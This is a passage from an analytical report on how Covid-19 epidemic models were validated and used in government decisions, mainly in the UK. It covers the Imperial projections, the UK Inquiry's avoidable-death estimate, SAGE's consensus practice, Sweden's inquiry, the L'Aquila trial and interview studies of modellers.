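The suppression figures look too low compared with what happened. The Inquiry's later calculations imply about 48,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The most pessimistic figure in the right-hand column is the same, but it covers all of Great Britain over two years. The comparison is imperfect because ministers did not switch measures on and off at the scenario's thresholds, but it does show that a model with a reputation for alarming numbers could also be too reassuring.

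Another Imperial scenario erred in the opposite direction. According to Wood and colleagues, Report 12 estimated about 35,000 first-wave deaths under a policy like Sweden's, but about 6,000 people died. If the scenario's policy was close to the real one, the modellers cannot say that their warning prevented the other deaths by changing the policy. Voluntary precautions may explain part of the gap, since Wood and colleagues list them among the things the models left out. If so, the assumption that people would not change their behaviour was wrong, though Ferguson and colleagues had themselves called such changes highly likely.

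### Running the code again

The Imperial team did not immediately publish its code. Software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran it independently for Codecheck, a service he had co-founded to test whether scientific programs reproduce their published results. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate on 29 May. The University of Cambridge reported that his figures mostly differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5%. Eglen did not review the epidemiology. His check showed that the published numbers followed from the program and its inputs, but it could have missed a wrong fatality rate or a consistent bug.

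*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) went further by presenting independent calculations that used the same code and the data available in March 2020. An earlier version, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, reports that CovidSim would have forecast the epidemic well if the modellers had assumed a higher initial reproduction number. That attributes much of the error to an input and less to the model. It is only weak evidence for the model, though, because the researchers already knew the outcome when they found a value that fitted it.

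CovidSim has 940 inputs, and the Imperial team had used a single value for most of them. A group of computational scientists later measured how much uncertainty this left out. With advice from the Imperial modellers, they chose the 19 inputs that affected the results most. They gave each one a range of plausible values, all equally likely, and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. For one of these, with a reproduction number of 2.4 and distancing triggered by 60 critical-care cases a week, Report 9 had given 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high.

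The group also calculated how much the program amplifies uncertainty by dividing the relative spread of its results by that of its inputs. The standard deviation was about 20% of the mean for a typical input and 61% for predicted deaths, a ratio of 3.1. With looser triggers and a higher reproduction number, the ratio was 2.0. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before case isolation began, and how far distancing reduced contacts. The last two depend on what people and officials do, so laboratory work on the virus would not have reduced the uncertainty in them.

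Even this wider range did not match recorded UK deaths well in either scenario. Deaths rose earlier than in the simulations, which suggests that the epidemic had started sooner than the Imperial team assumed. A range that reflects only uncertain inputs omits uncertainty about the starting conditions and the model's structure, so it can still be too narrow. The wider range would nevertheless have given ministers a better idea of the risk than the figure of 8,700 alone.

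### Checking the assumptions and the models separately

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tested its scenarios more systematically. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) covers 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four scenarios that ran 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The hub's researchers evaluated their own work, judging the assumptions before the projections.

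Most rounds used a pair of values, one low and one high, for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a variant spreads. A pair passed if the real value lay between the two. Where the scenarios specified weekly figures, it had to do so for most of the period. For example, if the scenarios had 70% and 80% of people vaccinated by the end, the pair would pass if the real figure was 75% and fail if it was 83%. The evaluators could check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 passed. They lacked the data to check assumptions about restrictions and compliance, the factors that a warning is most likely to change.

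In seven of the 14 rounds, new variants became dominant in ways that departed sharply from the scenarios' assumptions. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, and a median of 16, before an unforeseen variant took over. The teams needed about five weeks to get from agreed assumptions to published results, which used up some of that time. When Omicron appeared, the hub cancelled the release of a whole round.

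To test the models, the evaluators excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to the truth, which left 31% of the original material. In this subset, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 78% to 80% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, while the typical single model's contained only 40% to 42%. The models were therefore badly overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right, and new variants do not explain that part of the error.

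The ensemble's error was lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change, by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. It was much worse at predicting surges. When an outcome was rising, its central projection showed a rise only 24% of the time and a fall almost as often.

In both rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios' assumptions about how easily Delta would spread bracketed the true value, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size and scored worse than in any other period. The evaluators suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people relaxed their precautions during a quiet early summer. In the first Omicron wave, every pair of assumptions bracketed the true values, and the projections followed the weekly course of the epidemic well for three months. For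 cases and hospital admissions, they outperformed the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, even though those used more recent data.

The evaluators acknowledge that choosing the most realistic scenario afterwards gives scenarios an advantage over forecasts. They also found that the scenarios judged most realistic did not score best in 43% of comparisons, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They suggest that rerunning the same models with corrected assumptions would be a better test, because most of the remaining error would then come from the models. A government could require this rerun when it commissions the work, provided that the teams keep their code and inputs.

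### Omicron in England

Wood and colleagues report that in December 2021 the UK's modelling group projected serious problems in hospitals unless the government introduced stringent measures. The government did not introduce them, and the projected problems did not occur. Wood and colleagues plot hospital occupancy against the projections to show what happens when nobody validates a model.

The projections showed what would happen in England without stringent measures. Ministers declined to impose any, so the modellers cannot use their usual defence that a change of policy explains the difference between the projections and the outcome.

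A small epidemic can't explain why the Omicron scenarios were too high either. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* estimates from random testing that 6.89% of people in England were infected at the peak in January 2022. *Twin peaks*, which draws on the same survey, reports the highest rates of infection since testing began in May 2020. But a typical infection was much less likely to put someone in hospital than before. When infections rose again in March, admissions and deaths increased at much lower rates than in previous waves, which *Twin peaks* attributes to vaccination. The scenarios therefore failed mainly because they assumed Omicron was more severe than it was. A scenario that gave it the severity of Delta, the previous variant, would have been far too high even with the right number of infections.

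Assumptions about behaviour may also have been wrong. Brooks-Pollock, Northstone and colleagues (2023), in *Voluntary risk mitigation behaviour can reduce impact of SARS-CoV-2*, modelled the January wave in real time and concluded that voluntary precautions can reduce its impact. If people stayed at home because they had heard the projections, the modellers can partly defend their work. But caution that prevents infections does not explain why so many infections put so few people in hospital.

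*Chapter 5* argues that in November 2021 nobody could tell whether Omicron would be as mild in the UK as doctors were finding it in South Africa, because the UK had an older epidemic of a different kind, different vaccines and a different mix of ages. That uncertainty is a good reason to show ministers a range of severities, as modellers elsewhere did. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* describes two French scenarios from 22 December 2021, in which Omicron was half or a third as virulent as Delta. Both correctly projected that critical-care units would stay busy through January and February, although the modellers had been too optimistic about the state of the epidemic at the end of the year. The American hub also varied severity, using early South African data.

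The good outcome is weaker evidence for the ministers' decision than it might seem. They declined to act on a warning when its most important input, the variant's severity, was unknown, and the severity turned out in their favour. Had the variant been more severe, the same decision on the same evidence could have filled the hospitals. Anyone holding them to account should ask which severities they saw results for and whether they asked for others.

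### Lives saved, and the figure of 23,000

Counterfactual estimates are even harder to check. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) describes an early estimate by Imperial researchers that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May 2020 without lockdowns and other measures. They concluded that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives, including 470,000 in the UK. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that Swedish researchers objected in *Nature* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support the published conclusions.

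Wood and colleagues criticize the model for letting the reproduction number change only on dates when a government introduced or lifted a measure, so that it attributed every change in transmission to a measure. When they allowed the number to vary smoothly over time, they estimated that new infections peaked before the lockdowns. But a smooth curve spreads a sudden fall over the days on either side, which can make the decline appear to start too early. Deaths alone cannot easily show whether infections peaked before the lockdowns, because the time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients.

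The UK Inquiry's figure also comes from Imperial. The executive summary of Hallett's report stated that modelling "has established" that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if the government had imposed a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March. The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual ones.

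The paper's model divides the population into 19 age groups, and the modellers fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and tests. In an earlier version, Imperial's Report 41, the reproduction number could change only in straight-line segments. When Wood and colleagues replaced these with a flexible curve, estimated infections again peaked before the lockdown. If they are right, transmission was already falling under the voluntary measures the government had announced on 16 March, and the mandatory lockdown accounted for less of the fall.

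On 19 February 2026, Ed Humpherson, who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry about the wording of its summary, though he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. He objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the 48% estimate, because any such estimate has an interval around it and the modellers' assumptions add further uncertainty. He also objected that the summary described the wrong counterfactual. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week, but the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown.

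An invented example shows how much the estimate can depend on whether the voluntary measures are moved along with the lockdown. Suppose infections double every week until the voluntary measures begin, and reach 1,000 in the last week before them. They stay at 1,000 for the week between the voluntary measures and the lockdown, and then halve every week. The growth produces 2,000 infections, the level week 1,000 and the decline another 1,000, for a total of 4,000. If the voluntary measures and the lockdown both come a week earlier, every stage is half as large and the total falls by half, to 2,000. If only the lockdown comes a week earlier, the level week disappears and the total falls by a quarter, to 3,000. The real proportions depend on how much the voluntary measures achieved, which Wood and colleagues dispute with the Imperial modellers.

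In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said that the main report used more careful words and that the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. He conceded less about the counterfactual, writing that Knock and colleagues had not made clear that their estimate included the voluntary measures, and that Ferguson's confirmation did "not change the position". He said the Inquiry's finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier rested on the whole of the evidence, and one model's uncertainty did not alter it.

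The finding may well hold without the number, since witnesses had other reasons to think the government acted too late. But the summary and the press had given the number great weight, and Connah offered only to publish his letter beside the report, not to correct the report's description of the number. The regulator could not require a correction, because the Inquiry's reports fall outside its statutory remit. The public learned what the model had assumed only because the regulator asked Ferguson, almost six years after the lockdown.

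## What inquiries and court records show about the use of advice

The forecast archives do not record what ministers did with the forecasts. Public inquiries can show some of this, because they can compel testimony and obtain minutes, emails and private notes. The most detailed account is in *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the UK Inquiry's report on political decisions, which has a long chapter on scientific and economic advice.

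Most of the witnesses testified three years or more after the first lockdown, when they knew how the epidemic had turned out. Many had reputations to protect, as did the organisations that made written submissions. The Government Office for Science (2024), whose staff ran SAGE's secretariat, told the Inquiry that the advisory system needed no fundamental change, and warned against judging early decisions by later knowledge. The warning is fair, but the Office's own work was under review. Where testimony conflicts with a document written at the time, the document is usually better evidence.

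### What the modellers were asked

Earlier governments had used SAGE for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. At first, most requests for advice came from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee, but departments also went directly to SAGE's sub-groups. Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Inquiry that the questions were often "too granular for the evidence that was available". Requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Whitty thought it would have helped to have a central clearing house where senior scientists and policymakers ranked the requests.

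Officials asked for too much detail but told the modellers too little about what the government wanted to achieve. The aim determines which option looks best. Measures that keep patient numbers just below hospital capacity succeed if the aim is to protect hospitals, but may fail badly if the aim is to minimise deaths. In Wales, Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was. He was told it was essentially to reduce harm, and he was never convinced that the strategy became any clearer.

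Hallett concluded that the lack of stated objectives and "red lines" made the advisory groups conservative about which measures they modelled. She gives the example of Edmunds's doubt that a lockdown was politically acceptable. The modellers also share the blame, because SPI-M-O's members often brought analyses that nobody had requested and so could have modelled a lockdown in detail without a minister's request.

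### March 2020

By 29 January 2020, COBR had adopted a reasonable worst case of more than 800,000 deaths. By the end of February the revised figure was still over 500,000. Ministers had therefore known of a death toll on the scale of Report 9's half a million, as a planning scenario, for weeks before Imperial published the report on 16 March, and they had not restricted daily life.

They had also known how they could respond. On 25 February, SAGE discussed a package of measures that, judging by other countries' experience, had a realistic chance of cutting the reproduction number to about 1. The advisers warned that the package would slow the epidemic but not halt it. They also said more modelling was unlikely to change their conclusions soon, so policymakers would have to decide using the evidence they already had.

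The government introduced no general restrictions for almost three weeks. According to the BMA, the British doctors' association, the Inquiry called February a "lost month". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March. According to a note of a meeting that morning, the aim was to protect vulnerable people while "keeping as liberal an approach for others as we can". By 8 March, a government briefing compared home isolation, school closures and distancing for everyone, separately and in combination, and the remaining question was when to use them.

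Some of the modellers had doubts too. On 10 March Ferguson wrote to Ben Warner, one of Johnson's advisers, that a cure such as shutdowns and mass distancing "could be worse than the disease". Six days later, Ferguson's team called suppression the only viable strategy.

According to the Government Office for Science, three things changed in the week before 16 March. Advisers realised how far their data lagged behind events. Reports from hospitals and family doctors showed more infections than advisers had expected. And modellers obtained health service data they had been requesting for some time, which showed that patients would exceed critical-care capacity unless the government acted urgently. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* puts the turning point at 13 March, by which time it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated.

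When estimates of infections are too low, a government has less time to act than it thinks. If infections double every d days and the true number is k times the estimate, the epidemic is d × log₂(k) days ahead of the estimate. For example, if infections double every four days and the true number is four times the estimate, the epidemic is eight days ahead, and a government that planned to act in ten days has only two left.

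On 16 March COBR met to consider further measures. An extract from its minutes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), records: "On the basis of the NHS capacity model, further action should be taken." Officials then knew of 55 patients in intensive care and 55 deaths, 20 of which they had not yet announced. Those numbers alone were too small to justify the measures, so the decision depended on the model's projections. According to the same extract, SAGE agreed to base its advice on the health service's needs and on modelling, not on the limited evidence about whether people would comply. Johnson announced voluntary measures that day and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

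The minutes are the clearest evidence that a model changed a decision, though it did so largely because the modellers had new data rather than a new theory of the epidemic. Vallance told the Inquiry that the advisers had been "to a significant extent, flying blind". They could not have chosen the best day to intervene, because their estimate of the state of the epidemic may have been a week wrong, and Vallance accepted that SAGE had tried to be too precise about the timing.

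Participants still dispute who caused the delay. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, responded to the Inquiry's criticism of him by accusing it of rewriting history. According to BBC News, he said that the experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020 and had advised against serious restrictions. The Government Office for Science answers such charges by citing the record of 25 February, which shows that SAGE had identified the measures in time. Both sides have an interest in defending their own conduct. The record does not show that the scientists pressed ministers to act at once, and Vallance's concession about timing suggests that they did not.

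Most witnesses agreed that the measures should have come earlier, usually by days rather than weeks. They did not always make clear whether they meant the voluntary measures or the mandatory lockdown, and the same ambiguity affected the Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths.

### Consensus and dissent

SAGE's minutes set out one agreed view. The practice dates from a 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu, in which Deirdre Hine recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching agreement added two days at most.

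Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that SAGE and its sub-groups "put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He argued that presenting ministers with a single view gives them too few options and steers them toward one course of action.

Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, thought it would be worse to give a prime minister several conflicting opinions, because the prime minister would inevitably ask the chief advisers which one to believe. He thought the decision would then rest on one person's view rather than a position that many specialists had discussed and tested. Whitty accepted that leaving out dissent was a "potential weakness", but said that ministers could hear the range of opinion in other ways. He and Vallance described it in oral briefings, and departments sent observers to SAGE's meetings.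 Hallett was not fully persuaded, because the briefings helped only those who attended them or read a note afterwards, and she could not tell whether the observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

A consensus statement can convey disagreement about numbers more easily than disagreement about strategy. Medley explained that when one team's estimate of the reproduction number differed from the rest, SPI-M-O checked whether the team had used different data or assumptions. If the estimate still seemed sound, the group reflected it in the level of certainty it reported. Estimates of 1.1 and 1.5, for example, can become a range. But if most advisers want restrictions for everyone and one wants to protect mainly older people, no range can express the difference. Ministers may never hear of the minority's option unless the minutes describe it.

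SAGE could also have told ministers how sure it was of each statement, but Hallett found that it gave such ratings only occasionally. The Government Office for Science cites the minutes of 17 September 2020, in which SAGE had "high confidence" that hospital admissions were rising and "moderate confidence" that the reproduction number was above the latest estimate. Whitty said that SAGE should have used the ratings more thoroughly from the beginning. Even if it had, nobody could have checked them for calibration as statisticians checked the forecasts, because "high confidence" is not a stated probability.

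Hallett judged the consensus system effective on balance but accepted much of Woolhouse's criticism. She wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and explain what causes the uncertainty, and she wants advisers to give ministers a range of options.

Two House of Commons committees had been harsher in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021). They concluded that the gradual approach of early March was a deliberate policy that official advisers had proposed and ministers had adopted. They saw "a degree of groupthink" in that agreement, which they said made the UK less open to what other countries were doing. They also criticised ministers for not questioning the assumptions behind the advice enough. Hallett, who had far more documents, treated groupthink mainly as a danger that wider recruitment can reduce, and found that SAGE worked well.

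The Government Office for Science rejects any suggestion of groupthink and points out that SPI-M-O's mantra was "tell me why I am wrong". That is good evidence that the modellers challenged one another's results, but not that they challenged assumptions they all shared, such as the belief that a lockdown was politically impossible. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint experts who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. The committees' criticism and Hallett's praise can both be right, because a group can check its calculations rigorously and still fail to ask whether it is considering the right options.

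### What ministers understood and advisers heard back

Ministers need some grasp of a model to question it. In June 2020, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Something that doubles a person's risk in relative terms may raise their absolute risk only from one in a million to two in a million. In July, Vallance wrote that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". A prime minister who did not understand doubling times would have had trouble seeing why one week mattered so much in March.

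The notes record only one man's view, written when he was tired, and he described them as a way of letting off steam. But he wrote them at the time, so they are less prone to hindsight than his testimony. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, separately told the Inquiry that many ministers were not confident they could understand technical material.

The confusion between scenarios and forecasts damaged the modellers' credibility. In autumn 2020 the government used draft reasonable worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown in England publicly. When the epidemic did not match them, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. Whitty told the Inquiry that the advisers had not presented the scenarios as predictions, but that people often interpreted them that way.

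They had tried to prevent this. SPI-M-O wrote guides for ministers, and Angela McLean, its other co-chair, briefed journalists and arranged for two modellers to work part-time in the government's Covid taskforce. Hallett found that the misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic. She proposes having a short training module on scientific and modelling concepts ready for decision-makers and officials at the start of an emergency. This may help, but ministers had already received many explanations, and Vallance found that he often had to repeat them.

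Advisers also learned little about what happened to their work. Edmunds said that Whitty and Vallance were "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed. This protected the scientists from political influence, but it also meant that they could not find out how ministers had understood a scenario, or correct a misreading before ministers acted on it. James Rubin, who chaired the sub-group on behaviour, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". His co-chair, Lucy Yardley, said that working out which decisions the advice had affected was almost entirely guesswork. An epidemiologist in Wales could usually tell that he had answered a question only because the requests stopped.

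### The missing economics

SAGE did not advise on the economic effects of restrictions, and the government relied on the Treasury for this rather than setting up an equivalent body. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that her department had modelled individual decisions, such as how school closures affected parents' ability to work. It had not estimated how much a lockdown would reduce employment or output, or what the country would lose without one. The Treasury did not think it could identify a suitable counterfactual, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have harmed the economy by an unknown amount.

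That caution is defensible, but epidemiologists faced much the same problem and still published numbers. Ministers therefore had projections of deaths and hospital patients, but mostly general descriptions of economic harm.

The Treasury made strong claims without a model. In September 2020 ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to interrupt the spread of infection. A briefing for the Chancellor called its effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic cost of not imposing one. In late October, days before the second lockdown, Johnson wrote on a strategy paper: "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

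Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury had the necessary skills. Hallett found that this confidence was misplaced. McLean had identified "very substantial flaws" in one Treasury model, and the Treasury later conceded that it should have consulted more outside experts.

Hallett also wants the government to try to develop a single model that combines epidemiology, health and economics, which Lombardelli considered unworkable. Such a model could reveal effects that separate models miss. But to rank policies by a single score, modellers would have to set a value on a death relative to a lost job or a missed year of school. They would be making a choice that a minister should answer for, and few people outside the team might notice.

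### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness on government decision-making, called the phrase "very damaging" because it undermined ministers' accountability. He suggested they had used it as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Vallance said the phrase blurred the distinction between advice and policy.

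Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020. Hindsight may have influenced his memory. If his account is accurate, the government spent the next two months repeating a phrase that the prime minister already knew was inadequate.

Some politicians still defend the phrase. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that it put too much responsibility on scientists, because they gave advice and politicians made the decision. He described the procedure correctly, but not what the phrase implies. Arlene Foster, who was Northern Ireland's First Minister, was more candid about its appeal, calling it "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". Nicola Sturgeon came closer to the real position in April 2020, when she told Scots that the science would never be exact and that her government would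 also have to make careful judgements.

Ministers later departed from the advice or acted without it. On 23 June 2020 Whitty and Vallance warned a cabinet committee that its plan for reopening England was "treading the line between high risk and being foolhardy". Ministers lifted most restrictions on 4 July. Four days later the government announced Eat Out to Help Out, a restaurant discount scheme, without consulting SAGE. In October Vallance told the Cabinet Secretary that cases were likely to rise under a proposed three-tier system of local restrictions. Ministers introduced it anyway, and a second national lockdown began on 5 November.

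Ministers were entitled to reject the advice, but these decisions make it hard to argue that the models determined policy. The models strongly influenced ministers in mid-March, when they showed hospitals about to fail, but had much less influence in the summer and early autumn, when ministers wanted to reopen the economy and the danger seemed further off. The data were far better by then.

Vallance said that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", and the Government Office for Science relies on that division throughout its defence of the early response. It argues that SAGE had identified the available measures and elected politicians had to choose between them. The division is sound in principle, but if ministers say that they followed the science and scientists say that they only advised, nobody takes responsibility for the three weeks after 25 February. The advisers should explain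 how clearly they conveyed the urgency, and ministers should explain whether they asked what would happen if they waited.

Hallett thinks the phrase may also have contributed to the abuse that many scientific advisers suffered, because it implied that they had dictated the restrictions.

### Sweden's dependence on one agency

Sweden's government relied on the country's Public Health Agency, which had its own experts and considerable independence, rather than on a committee of academics. The government mostly chose voluntary measures. In its final report in February 2022, the Corona Commission, an official inquiry, found that approach broadly right but thought the country should have acted more forcefully in February and March 2020.

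The commission found that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible. It considered this an unsatisfactory way to make decisions in a serious crisis and said the government should have taken the lead itself.

Sweden had different institutions and a different policy from the UK, yet its inquiry also found that ministers relied too heavily on a single official view. This weakens the idea that the UK's problems came mainly from its consensus system. Van-Tam had warned that without a consensus the prime minister would depend on one person's opinion, and Sweden's arrangement came close to that. A government can avoid relying too heavily on either a consensus or one person only if someone other than the main adviser has the time and standing to challenge the advice.

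### What the UK government accepted

In its March 2026 response, the UK Government said it "broadly agrees" with the Inquiry's recommendations. It has changed its guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are invited to SAGE from the start of an emergency. It agreed to refresh its register of experts during 2026, but called open applications a "longer-term ambition" because of the work involved. It also promised to review the terms and support for SAGE's participants by 2027.

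The government kept the most discretion over publication. SAGE's minutes did not appear until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the lockdown began, so outside scientists could not examine the reasoning when it mattered most. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as soon as possible in a major emergency, with exceptions for good reasons, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

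The UK Government said that officials would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable. It also reserved the right of "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including the maturity of the advice and public opinion. These grounds for withholding advice are much looser than Hallett's. Advice is always immature at the start of a new epidemic, which is when outside challenge could help most. A minister could also cite public opinion to withhold advice that would embarrass the government. The government did not specifically commit to publishing economic advice, so the public may again see the scientific advice behind a decision but little else that informed it.

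Several of Hallett's most useful proposals are not among her 19 formal recommendations. They include confidence ratings in the minutes, regular feedback to advisers and training for ministers. In its response, the government answered only the formal recommendations and said it had passed the other findings to policy teams. It had already proposed two-way feedback between experts and officials in its reply to the Inquiry's first report, but it has not had to say publicly whether it accepts the other proposals.

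### The L'Aquila trial

An inquiry can criticise advisers but cannot punish them. An Italian court punished advisers after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes. On 31 March a group of experts met in the city to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy and that the situation was favourable. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy.

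Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, arguing that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and reassured people who would otherwise have left their homes. Prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Relatives testified that their families used to spend the night outdoors after strong tremors but had stayed inside this time because of the reassurance. In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

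In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It held him responsible for the reassurance, and Italy's highest court upheld the result a year later. The final judgment therefore separated the scientific assessment from what an official had told the public about it, whereas the original court had treated the two as one failure.

Many scientists argued that the convictions would distort future advice. Suppose an adviser thinks a disaster has probability p, and faces a penalty L for failing to warn of one that happens and a penalty F for a false alarm. To minimise the expected penalty, the adviser will warn whenever p is greater than F/(F + L). If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is one half. If a missed disaster can lead to prison and a false alarm carries no penalty, the adviser will warn however small the risk, and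 the public will learn nothing from the warnings. The adviser can also refuse to serve. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who chaired Italy's national risk commission at the time of the convictions, resigned in protest, saying the commission could not work under such conditions.

The prosecutors could answer part of this argument, because they wanted to punish carelessness and not honest error. Under that standard, a careful adviser would have nothing to fear from a disaster nobody could foresee. But a court hears such a case only after people have died, when a reassuring statement is most likely to look careless. It took two appeals and three years to clear the six scientists.

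## Interviews and surveys of officials and modellers

Researchers have privately asked modellers, advisers and officials questions similar to those put to witnesses at public inquiries, and in many more countries. Inquiry witnesses give evidence under their own names, whereas the researchers usually promised anonymity.

Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, interviewed 27 people in 12 countries and Hong Kong, recruited between April 2023 and May 2024. Fifteen were modellers and 12 were scientific advisers or officials, including heads of national health agencies. The researchers interviewed only two people in most places, and in five of the 13 they interviewed only modellers or only advisers and officials. They left out countries whose national governments had made little use of models, so the study can't explain why some governments did without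 them.

### How governments organised their modellers

Hadley and colleagues found four arrangements. The table gives an example of each, with the people who turned the results into advice.

| Arrangement | Example | Who explained the results to government |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Japan | The lead academic modeller |
| Small teams that divide the questions between them | South Africa | The most senior modellers |
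| Several teams with their own models, led by a committee of modellers | United Kingdom | Civil servants with modelling experience |
| Separate teams that report straight to government | South Korea | An infectious-disease specialist who was not a modeller |

Only a country with several modelling teams and a committee can routinely check one model against another. South Africa had too few modellers to give two teams the same question. South Korea had several teams, but they did not discuss their findings with one another, and non-modellers had to combine their reports.

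Governments also differed in where their modellers worked. In Canada, Colombia and Peru the main team worked inside government, while most other countries relied on universities. Interviewees' experiences were more similar between countries with similar arrangements than between countries in the same region or income group. Hadley and colleagues found no single best system, but they suspect that isolated teams are ineffective, because modellers in Uganda and South Korea struggled to find support or colleagues in their field. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but about two interviews per country are too few to establish it. The forecast scores are better evidence for having several teams.

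In interviews, modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru said they had assessed health or economic trade-offs, while interviewees from the UK, Colombia and France said that no such work existed. New Zealand's Treasury kept control of economic modelling, but the epidemic modellers linked their work to it informally. This was a more modest option than the single combined model that the UK Treasury's former chief economic adviser considered unworkable. The researchers did not assess how well the link worked. New Zealand's modelling committee later closed for lack of long-term funding, as did South Africa's.

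### The people in between

In the UK, the policy co-chair of the modelling committee and civil servants on its secretariat interpreted the results for policymakers. They agreed the heading of every slide with Cabinet Office officials and checked that a policymaker who read only the headings would understand what the results implied. Hadley and colleagues consider this a success and think governments that rely on outside modellers need such an advocate inside government.

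McCabe and Donnelly (2021), in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, emailed a survey to 174 people who had attended SAGE, its modelling group or similar bodies, nearly all in the UK. Forty-six replied between January and March 2021. John Edmunds thought the structures had "worked very well", but many respondents said that conversations about what to model went through the secretariat, and that information flowed mostly from modellers to decision-makers. One wanted "an actual conversation", because decision-makers often want to know more than the data can support. Others suggested that decision-makers should attend the committees and hear the debates. Their presence could make the scientists seem less independent, and some critics made that charge in 2020 when they learned that government officials had attended SAGE.

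Local leaders in the United States depended even more on people who could interpret models for them. *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* (Johnson, Biddell and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 44 leaders of health departments, schools, businesses, churches and other organisations, held between October 2020 and February 2021. A county official said of relying on the local health director, "We weren't out trying to vet the data or peer review it". This is sensible for someone without training, but it means the health director has to notice a bad model, because the officials who rely on the director won't check it themselves.

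An official who has heard a modeller's explanation may repeat it to a superior, who repeats it to a minister. Hadley and colleagues call this "re-translation". *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that, according to the French modeller Simon Cauchemez, detail was sometimes lost in this process, and making communication less hierarchical, with information flowing both ways, largely fixed the problem.

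### Graphs and measures

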